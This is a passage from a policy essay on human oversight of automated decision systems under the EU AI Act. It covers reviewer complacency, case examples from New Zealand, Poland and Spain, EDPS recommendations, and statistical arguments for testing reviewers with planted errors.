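The second system makes 70 percent fewer mistakes than the first, yet a larger number get past the supervisor. This result depends on how quickly the supervisor's vigilance falls. The second system would be the better choice if the supervisor still caught more than a third of its mistakes. Experiments support the general pattern, but laboratory studies cannot provide exact figures for a particular plant.

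It follows that, for high-stakes decisions, an organisation should not hand a task to a system that works well most of the time unless the system is significantly better at it than a competent person. This applies to each part of a decision separately, so a machine can take the parts it does almost perfectly while a person works on the rest instead of monitoring the machine. An obviously weak tool may also be acceptable as a second opinion, because people aren't tempted to rely on it instead of thinking, though the temptation grows as the tool improves.

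New Zealand's accident-compensation agency designed a system along these lines in 2018. The agency receives about two million claims a year and accepts around 96 percent of them. Its software approves simple claims, such as one for stitches after a cut, and passes the rest to staff, who decide those cases themselves instead of monitoring a stream of correct answers. Because the software cannot refuse a claim, its mistakes cost the agency money but don't deprive an injured person of treatment.

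This condition is hard to meet. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 decisions, a company needs about 30,000 test decisions without a single failure. That is feasible for loan files but not for emergencies at a gas plant. Judging whether a system is "better than a person" also requires considering how bad the mistakes are, since a controller that makes half as many errors may still be worse if one of them destroys the plant.

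Article 14 contains no such condition. A provider could sell a system of middling reliability and comply with the article by giving it a clear display and a working stop button, even though supervision is weakest at that level of reliability.

### Reasons for a person besides catching errors

A reviewer may be there to listen as well as to catch mistakes, but most of these objections assume only the second purpose. Someone refused a loan may want to explain that a debt is not theirs or that they have just started a new job, and to get an answer from somebody who can act on it. The reviewer then has information that the score did not include, so the poor results of people who only check a machine's output don't settle whether this kind of review is worthwhile.

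The act gives this role some support. It entitles people to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision such as a loan refusal, but this right does not cover infrastructure systems.

Green agrees that some decisions need individual judgement, but he doubts that a right to ask for human review helps much. The request comes after the harm, and many people lack the knowledge or means to make it. The reviewer also needs the authority to change the decision. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could formally change the result, but they had too many clients and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

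That example comes from *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The paper recommends that organisations provide clear ways to appeal and report errors, and that they look for patterns in the complaints, so that one applicant's complaint can reveal a fault affecting thousands who never complained.

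Complaints matter in industry too. Marshall residents called about the smell, but their calls never reached Enbridge's control room, where they would have given staff evidence independent of the system they were supervising.

### Testing the reviewer

The other reply to Green is that organisations can design oversight better and check whether it works. The EDPS accepts much of his criticism, warning in its paper that oversight can give a false sense of security and cannot make up for a system that is scientifically unreliable or violates fundamental rights. But it attributes the failures mainly to how organisations set up the work.

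The paper advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it were making the decisions by itself. Outside auditors should examine whether reviewers depend on the system uncritically. An audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation 95 percent of the time. Like a bank's override rate, that figure is a reason to investigate but does not prove a failure.

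Airport security offers a model for testing people during ordinary work. Software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage and immediately tells screeners whether they caught or missed them. Screeners see threats more often and get feedback that most loan officers never get. Control rooms should run such tests in a simulator, because an operator might shut down a real plant in response to a fictional fault.

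The EDPS also suggests having a second person check critical decisions. The AI Act already requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, with some exceptions. But people who share a monitoring task tend to put in less effort, so a second reviewer may add less than expected. The paper's version in which both people decide without seeing each other's answer should reduce this problem, though each may still assume the other will catch a mistake.

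Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) make a more direct proposal in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. They want organisations to replace the claim that a human is in the loop with "explicit tests of reviewing power". The tests would check whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to judge independently, and whether the organisation protects them when they disagree. For safety-critical decisions, they recommend guaranteeing a minimum level of review and setting failure thresholds at which the organisation must stop or withdraw the system.

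Kasneci and Kasneci suggest recording the average review time, the share of planted errors that reviewers detect, and how often reviewers override the system or escalate a case. Measuring review time would help fill the gap that Articles 14 and 26 leave. However, Kasneci and Kasneci present a framework and have not tested whether organisations that score well on these measures have fewer accidents.

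A useful test has to follow the planted error all the way to the outcome. Suppose that in simulator drills operators recognise 80 percent of an AI's dangerous recommendations. In 75 percent of those cases they act on their own judgement instead of deferring to the AI or waiting for a manager, and in 90 percent of the cases where they act, the intervention works in time. They then prevent the harm in

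*0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 54 percent*

of cases. A company that measured only recognition would report 80 percent. The separate figures also indicate what to fix, since better displays would do little for operators who see the danger and feel they need permission to act.

Passing such a test takes more drills than a company might expect. Even if operators prevented the harm in all 20 drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent. To be 95 percent confident that it is below 5 percent, the company would need 59 successes in a row. An operator who faced one planted error in each of two simulator sessions a year would take almost 30 years to complete them, so the company would have to pool results across operators or plant several errors in each session.
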